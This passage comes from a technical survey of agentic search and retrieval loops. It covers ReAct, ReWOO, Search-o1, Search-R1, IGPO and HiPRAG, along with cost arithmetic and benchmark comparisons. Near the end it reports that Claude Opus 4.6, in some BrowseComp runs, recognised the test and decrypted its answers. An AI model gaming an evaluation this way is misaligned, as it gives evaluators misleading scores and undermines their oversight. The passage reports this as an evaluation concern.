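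A year earlier, *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) had trained versions of GPT-3 to choose among search actions in a text-only web browser. The model could search Bing, follow a link, find text on a page, scroll, go back or quote a passage. Browsing ended when the model wrote a stop command, reached its limit on actions (100 in the main tests) or collected the maximum length of quotations. The model then wrote an answer from the quotations.

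WebGPT wrote no thoughts. At each step, the code gave it a new summary, including the question and the visible part of the current page. This summary was its only record of earlier steps, so it had nowhere to write that it had ruled out Farrington.

GPT-3 had not been trained on the browser's commands, so the researchers collected about 6,000 demonstrations from people and trained the model to imitate them. They also trained a second model to predict which of two answers people would prefer. In the main test, the largest WebGPT model wrote 64 answers to each question, and the researchers kept the one the second model scored highest. Human judges preferred these answers to the demonstrators' own 56% of the time, and to the top-voted answers on Reddit 69% of the time.

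The 64 attempts account for much of this. Judges preferred answers selected from them to single attempts by the same model 68% of the time. Nakano and colleagues suggest that it helps to visit many websites and judge them afterwards, because nobody can predict what a page will contain.

### The loop as a decision process

Mishra and colleagues describe these loops as a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model of choosing actions in sequence without seeing the whole situation. With subscripts left out, it is the list

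⟨S, A, Ω, O, π, M, T⟩.

| Symbol | Meaning | In the Hawaii run |
|---|---|---|
| S | The possible hidden states, here what the collection really contains on the matter | Wikipedia has a page that names Lingle as the state's sixth governor and another that gives her party |
| A | The actions: retrieving, reasoning, using other tools and STOP | search, lookup, thoughts, and finish, which is STOP |
| Ω | The possible observations | Any text that search or lookup could return |
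| O | The probability of each observation, given the state and the action | A search for Farrington's name is certain to return the opening of that page |
| M | The memory | The question and every thought, action and result so far |
| π | The policy, which gives the probability of each next action, given the memory | After step 2, perhaps 0.6 for trying another page, 0.3 for looking up Farrington's party and 0.1 for finishing |
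| T | How actions change the hidden state | They don't, because a search leaves Wikipedia as it was |

At step t, the system draws an action aₜ from π(a | Mₜ). A search adds its observation to the memory, so that

Mₜ₊₁ = Mₜ ∪ {oₜ},

and a thought adds itself in the same way. When the policy produces STOP, the model writes the answer from its memory. A step limit keeps the process from running forever.

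Mishra and colleagues give two inconsistent definitions of the state. The first is the knowledge in the collection, which the system cannot observe. The second is the "evolving task context", which includes the question, the reasoning and the retrieved documents, all of which the system can observe. This second definition describes the memory. The table uses the first because a partially observable process must have something hidden.

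They also give a goal for the policy, which is to maximise the expected value of

R(y, y\*) − λ Σ C(aₜ).

Here R scores the answer y against an ideal answer y\*, C is the penalty for each action, and λ sets how much the penalty matters. Suppose a right answer scores 1, a wrong one scores 0, and each search carries a penalty of 0.05 after multiplying by λ. After step 4, the model has Lingle's name. If it would name the party correctly 80% of the time without another search and 99% of the time with one, searching is worthwhile because the gain of 0.19 exceeds the penalty. If it would already be right 97% of the time, the gain is only 0.02 and it should stop. ReAct doesn't calculate this. Its policy is whatever PaLM tends to write after six examples, though later developers have used reinforcement learning to train for scores of this kind.

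IRCoT also fits most of this scheme. After a sentence without "answer is", its policy assigns probability 1 to searching with that sentence as the query. Mishra and colleagues exclude such systems by requiring the language model to supply the policy π, so this requirement separates the two kinds of loop.

Liu and colleagues use a similar model but take thoughts out of the set of actions. They split the policy into two factors:

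π(z, a | h) = π_reason(z | h) × π_exec(a | h, z),

where h is the history, z is the thought and a is the outward action. This makes it easier to see what a thought does. If the model writes at step 3 that Farrington governed too early, the second factor favours another page. If it writes that Farrington is the right governor, the second factor favours looking up his party, even though the search results are the same in both cases.

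### Where the plan is kept

The first thought in the Hawaii run is a plan. In ReAct, a plan is only text in the context window. It affects later steps because the model rereads it at each one, but no code checks whether the model follows it. A person can also easily edit it. In a text game about household chores, Yao and colleagues turned a failing run into a successful one by deleting a false sentence from one thought and adding hints to another.

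A plan-then-execute system keeps its plan as a separate list, and code works through the list. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *ReWOO*, had a model write the whole list before any search, using placeholders for results it did not have yet. For the Hawaii question, the list might be

```
E1 = search[sixth governor of Hawaii]
E2 = ask a model[Which person does E1 name?]
E3 = search[E2]
```

A final model call reads the plan and the results and writes the answer. The placeholders give the system feedback, but the steps stay the same whatever the searches return.

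The attraction is cost. ReAct sends the model its whole context again at every step. If the instructions, examples and question take up p word pieces and each step adds s more, a run of k steps needs

kp + s × k(k − 1)/2

word pieces of input. ReWOO needs roughly 2p + ks at most, for one call to plan and one to answer, plus any small calls within the plan. With p = 1,500, s = 200 and k = 5, that is 9,500 for ReAct and 4,000 for ReWOO.

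On 1,000 HotpotQA questions, with GPT-3.5 as the model, ReWOO was about as accurate as ReAct and used about a fifth as many word pieces per question (1,986 versus 9,795). GPT-4, acting as the grader, marked 42.4% of ReWOO's answers and 40.8% of ReAct's as correct, while ReAct was ahead on exact match by 32.2% to 30.4%. However, GPT-3.5 scored 41.6% with the same grader when it reasoned without searching. Neither design gained much from its searches, so the test is weak evidence of how they would compare on questions that need searching.

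### When a step fails

*Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (2025), a guide to plan-then-execute systems, describes ReAct's weakness as "short-term thinking", since the model chooses only one step at a time. A plan made in advance covers the whole task, but its later steps may depend on a wrong guess about what the first search will return.

Many designs combine a plan made in advance with a ReAct loop. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests planning the main steps and running a ReAct loop within each one. *A Good Plan is Hard to Find* (2025), a study of which plans help people and models answer questions, used this arrangement. Its loop works on one step until it submits a partial answer, then moves to the next. *ActionEngine* (2026) describes a system for operating websites and apps that runs a prepared program and switches to an observe-and-reason loop if an error occurs.

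Each design handles some kinds of failure better than others. An empty result is easy to notice, but the page about Farrington looks like a successful result.

| Design | The first search finds nothing | The first search finds Farrington |
|---|---|---|
| ReAct | The model picks another action | The model can reject him and search again |
| Fixed plan, as in ReWOO | The later steps run without a name | The later steps look up Farrington |
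| Prepared plan with repair after errors | If the code counts this as an error, a loop takes over | No error occurs, so the plan continues with Farrington |
| Plan that the model revises after every step | The model changes the remaining steps | The model can add a step to find the right governor |
| ReAct inside each step of a plan | The inner loop searches again | The inner loop can reject him, but only before it submits his name |

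In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) tested several such designs with three models on household, web and coding tasks. They did not test question answering, so their results are only a rough guide to search systems.

In one condition, the model wrote a plan and an ordinary ReAct loop received it as text. On three of the four benchmarks, only 12% to 45% of runs carried out the planned steps in order, depending on the model and the benchmark. The abstract gives the lower figure as 22%, but that omits one result in the paper's table. The plan also made little difference to success rates. With DeepSeek-V4, success rose from 44% to 48% on the household tasks and fell from 38% to 36% on the coding tasks.

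The measure of plan-following is not very reliable. A program checked whether the runs followed their plans, and its agreement with two human judges was 0.31 and 0.34 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The two judges agreed with each other only slightly more, at 0.35. The program also counts a skipped step as a failure to follow the plan, even if an earlier result has made that step pointless.

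Oota and colleagues also used code to enforce the plans. A fixed plan did better than ReAct without a plan in seven of the twelve combinations of model and benchmark, and revising the plan after each step did better than a fixed plan in seven of the twelve as well. Revision helped all three models on the household tasks, but two of them did better on the coding tasks with a fixed plan. One of these, Qwen3.6, solved 30% of the coding tasks with a fixed plan and 24% with a revised one. Revision evidently does not always help, perhaps because a model can replace a good plan with a worse one.

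### Search inside the model's reasoning

ReAct's question-answering format requires an action after every thought. By late 2024, developers had trained models such as OpenAI's o1 to reason at length before answering, and a missing fact early in the reasoning could lead to errors in all the later steps. In *Search-o1*, Li, Dong and colleagues (2025) found that one such model, QwQ-32B-Preview, wrote "perhaps" more than 30 times per answer on difficult science questions. They built a system that lets the model search partway through its reasoning.

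The instructions tell the model to write a query between two special markers when it needs information. When the closing marker appears, the code pauses the model and sends the query to a web search engine, which returns up to ten results. In a separate call, the same model reads the pages together with the query and its reasoning so far, and writes out the useful parts. The code inserts this shorter text after the query, and the model continues. In the paper's example, the model interrupts its count of the carbon atoms in a reaction product to look up the structure of a compound it is unsure about, then resumes counting.

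Condensing the pages saves space but can remove details needed to answer the question. If the shortened text about Farrington left out his dates, the model would have no basis for rejecting him.

On four sets of multi-hop questions, QwQ averaged 33.9% exact match with a single search, about 42% when it chose its own searches, and 44.0% when it also condensed the pages it found. On two sets of single-hop questions, the same three methods averaged 47.6%, 47.8% and 48.7%. These figures do not separate the effect of feedback from that of model control. Long reasoning also seemed to matter little for multi-hop questions, since Qwen2.5-32B, an ordinary model of the same size, also averaged about 42% when it chose its own searches. On the science questions, however, choosing searches instead of using a single search raised QwQ's score from 58.6% to 61.6%, while Qwen2.5's fell from 47.5% to 47.0%.

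*Beneficial Reasoning Behaviors in Agentic Search and Effective Post-training to Obtain Them* (2025) sets out a standard version of the loop, based on common practice by that time. At each step the model reasons and then chooses to search, answer or summarise. After a search, the new context is

cₖ₊₁ = cₖ + yₖ + infoₖ,

where cₖ is the old context, yₖ is what the model has just written and infoₖ is what the search returned. If the model chooses to summarise, the summary replaces the whole context. This allows long runs to fit into a limited context window, and unlike in WebGPT, the model decides when to summarise and what to keep. But if its summary doesn't mention that it has ruled out Farrington, it may have to do so again.

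Tang and colleagues describe several extensions of these loops. Some give the model more ways to move around a collection. A-RAG and DocNavRAG let it navigate the structure of documents, and Graph-R1 lets it follow links in a graph of facts. Mishra and colleagues describe a system with word-matching search, embedding search and a tool for reading chosen parts of a document. It was more accurate than fixed retrieval methods and retrieved less text.

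Other systems divide the work among several models or several copies of one model. In MA-RAG, one model plans, another defines each step, a third extracts evidence and a fourth writes the answer, so planning is again separate from searching. The models have to exchange messages and may collect the same evidence twice. Tang and colleagues consider the arrangement worthwhile only if the benefits of specialisation outweigh these drawbacks.

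## How models are trained to search and to stop

Examples in a prompt show a model how to write a search command, but they do not change its parameters. Developers can also train a model to imitate recorded runs, as ReAct and WebGPT did, but someone has to produce those runs, and the model learns only the strategies they contain.

Since early 2025, many developers have used reinforcement learning instead. The model makes its own attempts at a question, and training makes the successful ones more likely. The developer needs only questions with known answers. *ReSearch* (2025) and *Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) both took this approach, and the *Search-R1* system became a common starting point for later work.

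### Search-R1

Training repeats five steps.

1. The model receives a question and short instructions. They tell it to reason whenever it gets new information, to put any query between two search markers, and to put its answer between two answer markers. They recommend no search strategy.
2. As in Search-o1, the model pauses at each query while the code searches. The code then adds three passages from a 2018 copy of Wikipedia to the context.
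3. The run ends when the model answers or reaches a limit on actions. If the model writes neither a query nor an answer, the code inserts a sentence telling it to rethink.
4. The code gives the run a reward of 1 if the answer exactly matches the reference and 0 if it does not.
5. An update to the parameters makes high-scoring runs more probable and low-scoring runs less probable.

In symbols, training looks for the parameters θ that maximise

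E[r(x, y)] − β × KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref).

Here x is a question, y is a trajectory, and r is the reward. The first term is the average reward when the model π_θ produces trajectories with the search engine's help. The second term penalizes the model for moving too far from π_ref, a copy of the model from before training. KL measures the difference between the two models' word probabilities, and β sets the size of the penalty.

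Jin and colleagues tried two methods of doing the update. The simpler one, GRPO, runs the model several times on each question and compares the rewards. Run i gets the advantage

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean) / standard deviation,

where both statistics cover the runs on that question. If two of five runs on the Hawaii question end in "Republican", the mean reward is 0.4 and the standard deviation is 0.49. The two successful runs get an advantage of 1.22 and the other three get −0.82. The update raises the probability of the text in the first two and lowers it in the rest, with a cap on how far each probability can move at once. The other method, PPO, replaces the group average with a second network's estimate of the expected reward. Jin and colleagues used PPO for their main results because GRPO, although it learned faster, sometimes collapsed late in training.

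The retrieved passages are part of the trajectory, but the model did not write them. If the update included them, a successful run would also train the model to reproduce Wikipedia's sentences about Lingle. The code therefore multiplies each word piece's contribution by I, which is 1 for text from the model and 0 for text from the retriever. A 7-billion-parameter model averaged 43.1% exact match over seven datasets with this mask, compared with 34.3% without it. *Information-Gain Calibrated On-Policy Distillation for Deep Search Agents* (2026) still leaves retrieved text out of its training updates.

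The table gives average exact match scores for two sizes of the Qwen2.5 model. Where the researchers trained two versions with the same method, it shows the higher score.

| Method | 7 billion parameters | 3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Single search, no further training | 30.4% | 27.0% |
| IRCoT, no further training | 23.9% | 18.1% |
| Search-o1, no further training | 20.6% | 25.5% |
| Reinforcement learning without search | 27.6% | 22.9% |
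| Search-R1 | 43.1% | 32.5% |

Without further training, both loops did worse than a single search, evidently because small models handle them badly. Search-R1 did best at both model sizes, including on average over the five datasets it was not trained on. However, the comparison did not include a model trained by reinforcement learning to answer from one fixed search, so some of Search-R1's advantage could come from learning to read passages and word short answers rather than from learning to choose its searches.

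### Giving credit to single searches

If a run on the Hawaii question searches for the sixth governor, then for the global warming bills, then for Linda Lingle, and answers correctly, GRPO gives all three queries the same advantage, although the second contributed nothing. A run that mistakes Farrington for the governor also gets full reward, because he was a Republican too. PPO's second network can give different steps different credit, but it has to learn to do this from the same final scores.

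With GRPO, the model also learns nothing from a question when every run on it gets the same reward, because all the advantages are then zero. If each of 16 runs has a 5% chance of success, the chance that all of them fail is 0.95¹⁶, or 44%.

Wang, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Information Gain-based Policy Optimization*, proposed IGPO, which rewards each search by how much it raises the model's probability of the correct answer. After each turn t, the code computes

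pₜ = exp[(1/L) × Σ log π(aⱼ)],

where a₁ to a_L are the word pieces of the correct answer and π(aⱼ) is the probability the model gives to each one, given everything before it. This is the geometric mean of those probabilities. The reward for the turn is pₜ − pₜ₋₁. The final turn gets the F1 score of the answer instead.

With invented probabilities, the run above might go as follows.

| Turn | Probability of "Republican" afterwards | Reward |
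|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.40 | |
| Search for the sixth governor | 0.45 | +0.05 |
| Search for the global warming bills | 0.42 | −0.03 |
| Search for Linda Lingle | 0.95 | +0.53 |
| Answer | | 1 (F1) |

The code puts the rewards from all runs on a common scale, then credits each turn with its own reward plus all later rewards in the run. The first search gained only 0.05, but it supplied the name used in the third, so it should get some credit for the third search's gain. The second search also gets credit for that gain, even though it was useless.

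Wang and colleagues compared IGPO with GRPO on seven datasets. IGPO raised average F1 from GRPO's 51.9% to 58.7% for a 7-billion-parameter model and from 32.3% to 47.6% for a 3-billion-parameter one. They attribute the smaller model's larger gain to how often all the answers in a group were wrong. Search rewards without the final F1 reward did only slightly better than GRPO, at 52.8% and 34.4%, so most of the improvement came from combining the two rewards.

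The probabilities come from a model that changes during training, so the same search can earn a different reward later. *CIGPO* (2026) avoids this by computing them with a frozen copy of the model. Both methods need a known answer for every training question, and neither solves the Farrington problem. A page that calls Farrington a Republican would likely raise the probability of "Republican", so the search that found it would earn a reward.

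### When another search is worth its cost

Search-R1's reward does not penalize searching, and Jin and colleagues found that their model searched more often as training went on. To limit searching, a designer can subtract a penalty for each search from the answer's score, as in the objective from Mishra and colleagues. Another search is then worthwhile only if its expected gain in the answer's score exceeds the penalty.

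That gain has to include what later searches could add. Let Q(M) be the expected score for answering now from memory M, c the cost of a search, and M′ the memory after it. The best achievable value is

V(M) = max{Q(M), E[V(M′)] − c},

and the model should stop when the first term is at least as large as the second.

Suppose the model knows nothing about Lingle and each search costs 0.05. The probabilities below are again invented.

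| Searches before answering | Chance of a right answer | Chance minus cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| 2 | 0.97 | 0.87 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 0.83 |

The best choice is to stop after two searches, because a third adds 0.01 and carries a penalty of 0.05. But a model that looked only one search ahead would never start, since the first search adds just 0.02. *Bayesian Sequential Search with Censored Observations* (2026), a mathematical study of search in general, proves that looking one search ahead is optimal if the gain from a search can never rise back above the penalty once it has fallen below it. Multi-hop questions don't meet that condition, because the name found by one search can make the next far more valuable.

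Failed searches matter as well. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) analyses a system that has asked a person for help and can keep searching while it waits. After k failures, the expected benefit of one more search is

q(k) × (η + w/a),

where q(k) is the chance that it succeeds, η is the fee for the person's answer, and w/a is the expected cost of the wait. In the paper's example, this benefit covers the cost of a search until five have failed.

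These rules are easy to apply when the probabilities are known, but a language model has to estimate them, and its estimates of its own knowledge are unreliable.

### Too many searches and too few

In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) tested nine models, all from 2025 or earlier, on 1,188 questions. Half of the questions, such as who won the 2030 football World Cup, had no definite answer. A model succeeded on those if it declined to answer or pointed out the problem.

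Access to search raised average accuracy on the answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8%, but lowered the success rate on the unanswerable ones from 54.7% to 47.7%. The paper's figures for these changes, 24.0% and 12.8%, are relative. The success rate probably fell partly because documents seldom state that something is unknown. Only 13–22% of the passages that models retrieved for unanswerable questions indicated that there was no answer.

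The researchers also calculated the cost per correct response:

total cost / number of correct responses.

Resource use per question is the number of word pieces the model writes, plus a quarter of the number it reads, plus 500 for each search. Search doubled the average from 382 to 765. This alone does not prove that the models searched too much, because it is an average and useful searches also add to it. The stopping rule depends on what each additional search contributes, and a test in which researchers varied how many searches OpenAI's o4-mini could make is better evidence of that. Accuracy on answerable questions rose sharply with the first search and levelled off at a limit of about seven, while resource use per correct response kept rising up to the highest limit, 19.

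When Xie and colleagues changed the instructions to tell six of the models that declining to answer was acceptable, success on unanswerable questions rose from 50.2% to 60.2%, and the cost per correct response fell by about a quarter. Accuracy on answerable questions fell by 1.5 points.

A fixed penalty for each search can instead make the model stop searching when it still needs to search. In *HiPRAG*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried to reward the model both for searching when it needed to and for not searching when it didn't. They had the model divide its run into steps, each with or without a search, and used other models to check the steps.

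- To detect a needless search, the code gives the model the query alone, with no passages. If its answer means the same as the conclusion it drew after searching, the search counts as needless.
- To detect a missing search, a checking model reads each step that the model took from memory. If the step contains an error, the model should have searched.

The first check tests only whether the two conclusions match, not whether they are true. If the model wrongly names Farrington both from memory and after searching, the search counts as needless, even though a better search would have corrected the mistake.

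The reward for a run is

R = 0.8A + 0.2F + 0.4 × A × F × (good steps / all steps),

where A is 1 for a correct answer and F is 1 for the required format. A correct run in the right format scores 1.3 if three of its four steps are good, and 1.4 if all four are. A wrong answer in the right format scores 0.2 however good its steps, so the model cannot profit from skipping searches at the expense of the answer. The bonus is still part of a single score for the whole run. It favours runs with more good steps without crediting those steps individually.

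Wu and colleagues also tested each half of the bonus separately on a 3-billion-parameter model, counting an answer as correct if it contained the reference answer.

| Reward | Correct answers | Searches that were needless | Steps from memory that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer and format only | 59.3% | 6.1% | 47.5% |
| Bonus for avoiding needless searches | 58.8% | 4.9% | 52.7% |
| Bonus for avoiding missing searches | 63.3% | 6.6% | 16.9% |
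| Both bonuses | 64.1% | 4.9% | 38.1% |

Searching too little was the bigger problem for this model. Nearly all the improvement came from discouraging it from skipping searches it needed. Discouraging needless searches slightly lowered accuracy and made errors from memory more common. The checking models also supplied the rewards during training, so the last two columns may overstate the method's benefits, but the accuracy figures do not depend on those models.

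With a 7-billion-parameter model and GRPO, the full method raised accuracy from 61.2% to 67.2%. Needless searches fell from 5.2% to 2.3% of all searches, and errors fell from 43.3% to 32.6% of the steps the model answered from memory. The paper's abstract gives a much larger drop in needless searches, from over 27%, but that starting figure comes from earlier work with other systems.

### Control that a model does not use

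A model with full control over its searches can still rarely search. In *A Picture of Agentic Search*, Pezzuti, Frieder and colleagues (2026) recorded the runs of two released Search-R1 models on about 7,400 HotpotQA questions. They divided each run into frames, with one query, its results and the model's reasoning in each. The trace length is the number of frames in a run, so it is zero when the model answers without searching.

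The 3-billion-parameter model had a mean trace length of 0.05. It made 284 searches with one retrieval setup and 296 with another, so it did not search on at least 96% of the questions. The 7-billion-parameter model had mean trace lengths of 1.66 and 1.36 with the same setups. Its search totals, 21,700 and 18,400, imply about 2.9 and 2.5 searches per question, which should match the trace lengths because each frame has one query, but do not. The larger model searched far more than the smaller one by either measure.

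Knowing the answers is unlikely to be why the smaller model skipped searches. In Jin and colleagues' tests, a model of the same size trained to reason without search got only about 21% of HotpotQA questions right. The code let the smaller model search at any point, but on nearly every question it behaved like a fixed pipeline with no search step. On rare occasions it searched repeatedly, and one run on a set of open-ended research questions reached 186 frames.

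Size may not fully explain the difference, because the names of the released files suggest that the two models came from different versions of the training. Other 3-billion-parameter models trained with the Search-R1 method do search. Wu and colleagues counted an average of 2.45 searches per question for one of them, which their own method reduced to 1.75. Jin and colleagues' 3-billion-parameter model scored 40.6% on Natural Questions, against 22.6% for its counterpart without search. That gap would be hard to explain if the model almost never searched.

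## When an adaptive loop finds more than a fixed pipeline

A loop takes more computation than a single search, so it is only worth running when the results of one search help with the next. Simple arithmetic shows how much those results can help, and on which questions they make no difference.

### The arithmetic of a chain

Suppose the answer to a question lies at the end of a chain of h pages. The system can locate the first page at the start, and each page identifies the next one, which could be any of b pages. A loop follows the chain one page at a time and reaches the answer after reading h pages.

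A system that picks all its pages in one batch cannot see which page comes next. To be sure of getting the whole chain, it has to read the first page, the b pages that could come second, the b² pages that could come third, and so on. That makes

1 + b + b² + … + bʰ⁻¹ = (bʰ − 1)/(b − 1)

pages. For b = 10 and h = 3, the batch has 111 pages, while the loop reads 3. If the batch can have only three pages too, it covers one of the 100 possible chains and has a 1% chance of containing the right one.

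A system that can run two batches fetches far fewer pages. Its first batch contains the opening page and the ten possible second pages, which is enough to identify the third page, and its second batch contains only that third page. The total is 12 pages, so a single round of feedback avoids 99 of the 108 extra pages. Shao and colleagues' system also gained the most in its second round.

The saving comes from using the results of each search to choose the next one, whether the model or the code makes that choice. A rule that always searches for the name on the most recently retrieved page achieves the full saving.

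If the pages don't form a chain, a loop reads no fewer pages than a batch. For the question about Michael Jordan and Kobe Bryant, both read two pages, and the batch gets them sooner. The loop also loses its advantage if the model already knows the linking facts, such as who Hawaii's sixth governor was. If the model knows only enough to narrow each set of ten candidates to two, the batch still shrinks from 111 pages to 7.

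Real loops do worse than this because they can make a mistake at any step. If a loop reads each page correctly 90% of the time, it gets through three pages without a mistake only 73% of the time. Real batches often do better than this because each search returns several passages, and one may be a shortcut, such as a list of governors with their parties.

### How prior knowledge changes the number of searches

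Blum, Hsu and colleagues (2025) study the role of the model's knowledge mathematically in *Prior Knowledge Makes It Possible*. They treat facts as links in a network. "Alice likes pizza" links Alice to pizza, and "pizza is an Italian food" links pizza to Italian food. To answer a question, the system must find a path of true links between two items. The model knows some links from training, and each search takes one item and returns one of its links at random.

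The number of searches depends on n, the number of items in the network.

| What the model knows at the start | Searches needed |
|---|---|
| Random facts, dense enough to join most items into one large cluster | A constant number on average, however large n is |
| Random facts, too sparse to form such a cluster | At least on the order of √n |
| Every fact except one that bridges two halves of the network | On the order of n |

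When the model's knowledge is dense, it can cross most of the network from memory and needs only a few searches to connect each end of the question to the large cluster of facts it knows. When its knowledge is sparse, those facts form many small, disconnected groups, and answering a question can take about √n searches in a network of n items. For a million items, that is 1,000 searches, which is far too many for one question.

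Suppose 1,000 items form two groups of 500, and each group has a central item linked to the other 499. The model knows all these links but is missing the bridge between the groups, a single link from an outer item in the first to an outer item in the second. Even if searches never return a fact the model already knows, it has to try the outer items of one group one by one, which takes 250 searches on average.

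The system can choose each of those searches after seeing all the earlier results, but a failed search gives no hint of where the bridge is. A batch would need all 499 searches to be sure of finding the bridge, so feedback helps only by letting the loop stop early. It can help more only if the results narrow down the next search, as the passage about Lingle does.

Real retrievers match text rather than returning facts at random, so these growth rates do not apply to them directly. The dependence on prior knowledge probably still applies, so the same question can require a loop with one model and only a single search with another.

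### Ferrazzi and colleagues' comparison

*Is Agentic RAG worth it?* (Ferrazzi, Cvjeticanin et al., ACL 2026) compares the two designs directly. The fixed pipeline had a router, HyDE rewriting, a retriever and a reranker. In the other system, which the paper calls an agent, the model could only search or answer.

They used four datasets: general questions from Natural Questions (NQ), finance questions from FiQA, claims to check from FEVER, and the English-language section of CQADupStack, where the task is to find earlier forum posts that asked the same question. The collections range from about 40,000 to 5.4 million documents. Questions have an average of 1.2 to 2.6 relevant documents, depending on the dataset, and most of the tasks don't require using one document to find the next. On these numbers, there is little reason to expect feedback to help.

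The first table compares how well the two systems worded their queries. The scores are nDCG@10, multiplied by 100.

| Query | FiQA | NQ | FEVER | CQADupStack | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user's own words | 45.3 | 43.7 | 66.2 | 45.8 | 50.3 |
| Pipeline's rewriting | 43.5 | 43.9 | 81.1 | 42.8 | 52.8 |
| Agent's rewriting | 43.2 | 51.7 | 83.1 | 44.3 | 55.6 |

The agent averaged 2.8 points higher than the pipeline, and about 70% of that lead came from NQ. On FiQA and CQADupStack, both systems did worse than a search with the user's own words.

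Ferrazzi and colleagues attribute the agent's leads to its freedom to decide when and how to rewrite a query. The prompts in their appendix make that explanation less convincing. The agent had instructions to always write a passage that answers the question, which is roughly what HyDE does. Its instructions also specified the kind of text for each dataset, such as a longer factual statement for FEVER, while the pipeline's prompt always specified a passage. Better-fitted instructions could explain the agent's small leads on FEVER and CQADupStack, but not its lead on NQ, where both prompts specified a passage.

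The researchers then compared the pipeline's reranker with the agent's ability to search again. They used only FiQA and CQADupStack, because the agent would have needed more than seven days for each of the larger collections. The pipeline with rewriting and reranking averaged 49.5, a plain search averaged 45.5, and the agent averaged 43.9.

This result provides little evidence about control because the agent had no reranker and seldom searched again. The score also counted only the agent's last search, ignoring any relevant documents it had found only in earlier ones. A designer can give an agent a reranker, as Ferrazzi and colleagues suggest.

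### The FEVER routing result

Ferrazzi and colleagues also tested whether each system searched when it should. For each of three datasets, they gave the systems 250 real questions that required a search and 250 off-topic ones, generated by GPT-4o, that did not. The agent's F1 was 98.8% on FiQA and 99.8% on CQADupStack, compared with 95.7% and 96.6% for the pipeline. On FEVER, however, the agent scored 64.6% and the pipeline 87.9%.

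The paper's text gives the FEVER gap as 28.8 points, but the scores in its table differ by 23.3. The text also blames the agent for often searching when it should not have. The table implies the opposite. Recall here is the share of real questions for which the system searched, and the agent's was 49.3%. Precision is the share of its searches that were for real questions. Rearranging the F1 formula gives

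P = F1 × R / (2R − F1) = 0.646 × 0.493 / (0.986 − 0.646) = 0.94.

The agent searched for about 8 of the 250 off-topic questions and about 123 of the 250 real claims, which was too few. Skipping some of those searches may have done no harm, since the model could have already known whether a claim was true, but the test did not score its answers.

### Costs of the agent

On average, the agent read 3.3 times as many word pieces as the pipeline, wrote 1.9 times as many and took 1.5 times as long. The delay varied with the model. With GPT-4.1-nano, the agent took 10.2 seconds to answer a FiQA question, compared with 9.0 for the pipeline. With Qwen3-32B, the agent took 102 seconds to answer a CQADupStack question, compared with 44 for the pipeline.

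Ferrazzi and colleagues ran both systems with four Qwen3 models, from 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters, and the agent's answers improved with model size at about the same rate as the pipeline's. Another language model judged the answers. On a sample of the forum answers, it agreed with human judges 65.4% of the time, while the humans agreed with each other 71.9% of the time.

For questions like these, the main reason to choose the agent is that it wrote better queries on NQ, but a designer has to weigh that against roughly three times as much reading. The pipeline's advantage is less certain than its reranking score suggests, because much of it comes from a component the agent lacked.

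### Comparisons on multi-hop questions

Feedback should matter more on multi-hop questions. Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning in Trees*, compared several methods on 200 questions from each of three multi-hop datasets. The table gives F1 scores on each dataset for GPT-4o-mini and the three-dataset average for the smaller Qwen2.5-14B.

| Method | MuSiQue | 2WikiMultihopQA | HotpotQA | Qwen, average |
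|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single search | 29.8 | 50.6 | 56.9 | 48.0 |
| Split the question, then search for every part | 37.5 | 56.9 | 60.0 | 43.4 |
| IRCoT | 43.1 | 57.8 | 59.9 | 41.7 |
| Iter-RetGen | 38.4 | 58.4 | 57.8 | 50.1 |
| Shi and colleagues' tree method | 54.4 | 75.1 | 65.3 | 63.3 |

Splitting the question produces several queries without feedback, so comparing this method with IRCoT gives some idea of what feedback adds. With GPT-4o-mini, IRCoT scored 5.6 points higher on MuSiQue, 0.9 higher on 2WikiMultihopQA and 0.1 lower on HotpotQA. These differences roughly fit the arithmetic. HotpotQA includes comparison questions that don't require chained steps, while Ji and colleagues note that MuSiQue has questions with two to four steps and controls for disconnected reasoning.

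With Qwen, IRCoT did worse than a single search on all three datasets. Shi and colleagues attribute such failures to error propagation, in which an early mistake spoils every later step. A loop depends on the model writing a useful sentence each time, and a weaker model's bad sentences can hurt the results more than the extra searches help.

Their own method gives the code more control. The model splits the question into a tree of smaller questions, and the code works through the tree from the bottom up, passing each answer to the question that depends on it. If a search fails, the method rewords the query and tries again, so it has feedback even though the code sets the order of the steps. The tree structure may not be the only reason for the method's lead, because it also does much more work. It considers five candidate trees and, for each smaller question, generates five answers and chooses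 the most common one.

Differences of a few points could easily be chance with 200 questions per dataset. Shi and colleagues also took some of the other methods' scores from earlier papers instead of rerunning those methods. The large gap between IRCoT and a single search on MuSiQue is more reliable than the small differences elsewhere in the table.

### BrowseComp

The strongest results for adaptive loops come from BrowseComp, a 2025 set of 1,266 questions whose answers are hard to find but short and easy to check. Human trainers wrote the questions, as *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (2025) describes. The test's makers confirmed that ChatGPT, with or without browsing, and an early version of OpenAI's Deep Research could not solve them. Because the makers selected questions that existing systems failed, BrowseComp scores do not measure how often ordinary questions need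 a loop.

Scores on BrowseComp have risen quickly. Wizwand's *Web Browsing and Navigation on BrowseComp*, a list from November 2025, shows OpenAI's Deep Research at 51.5%, GPT-5 at 54.9% and ChatGPT agent at 68.9%. By October 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol led Steel.dev's ranking with 92.2%. With a single agent, Claude Opus 5 scored 90.8% and Sol scored 90.4%, according to the same page. In November, DeepReinforce reported 86.6% for its model Ornith-1.5-397B, according to LLM Reference.

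Some of the later scores may be too high because the answers have leaked. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports that answers appear in academic papers, blog posts and GitHub issues, where a model can find them during the test. In some runs, Claude Opus 4.6 recognised the test and decrypted its answers. Those runs still show skill at searching, but not the kind the question was meant to test.

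### BrowseComp-Plus

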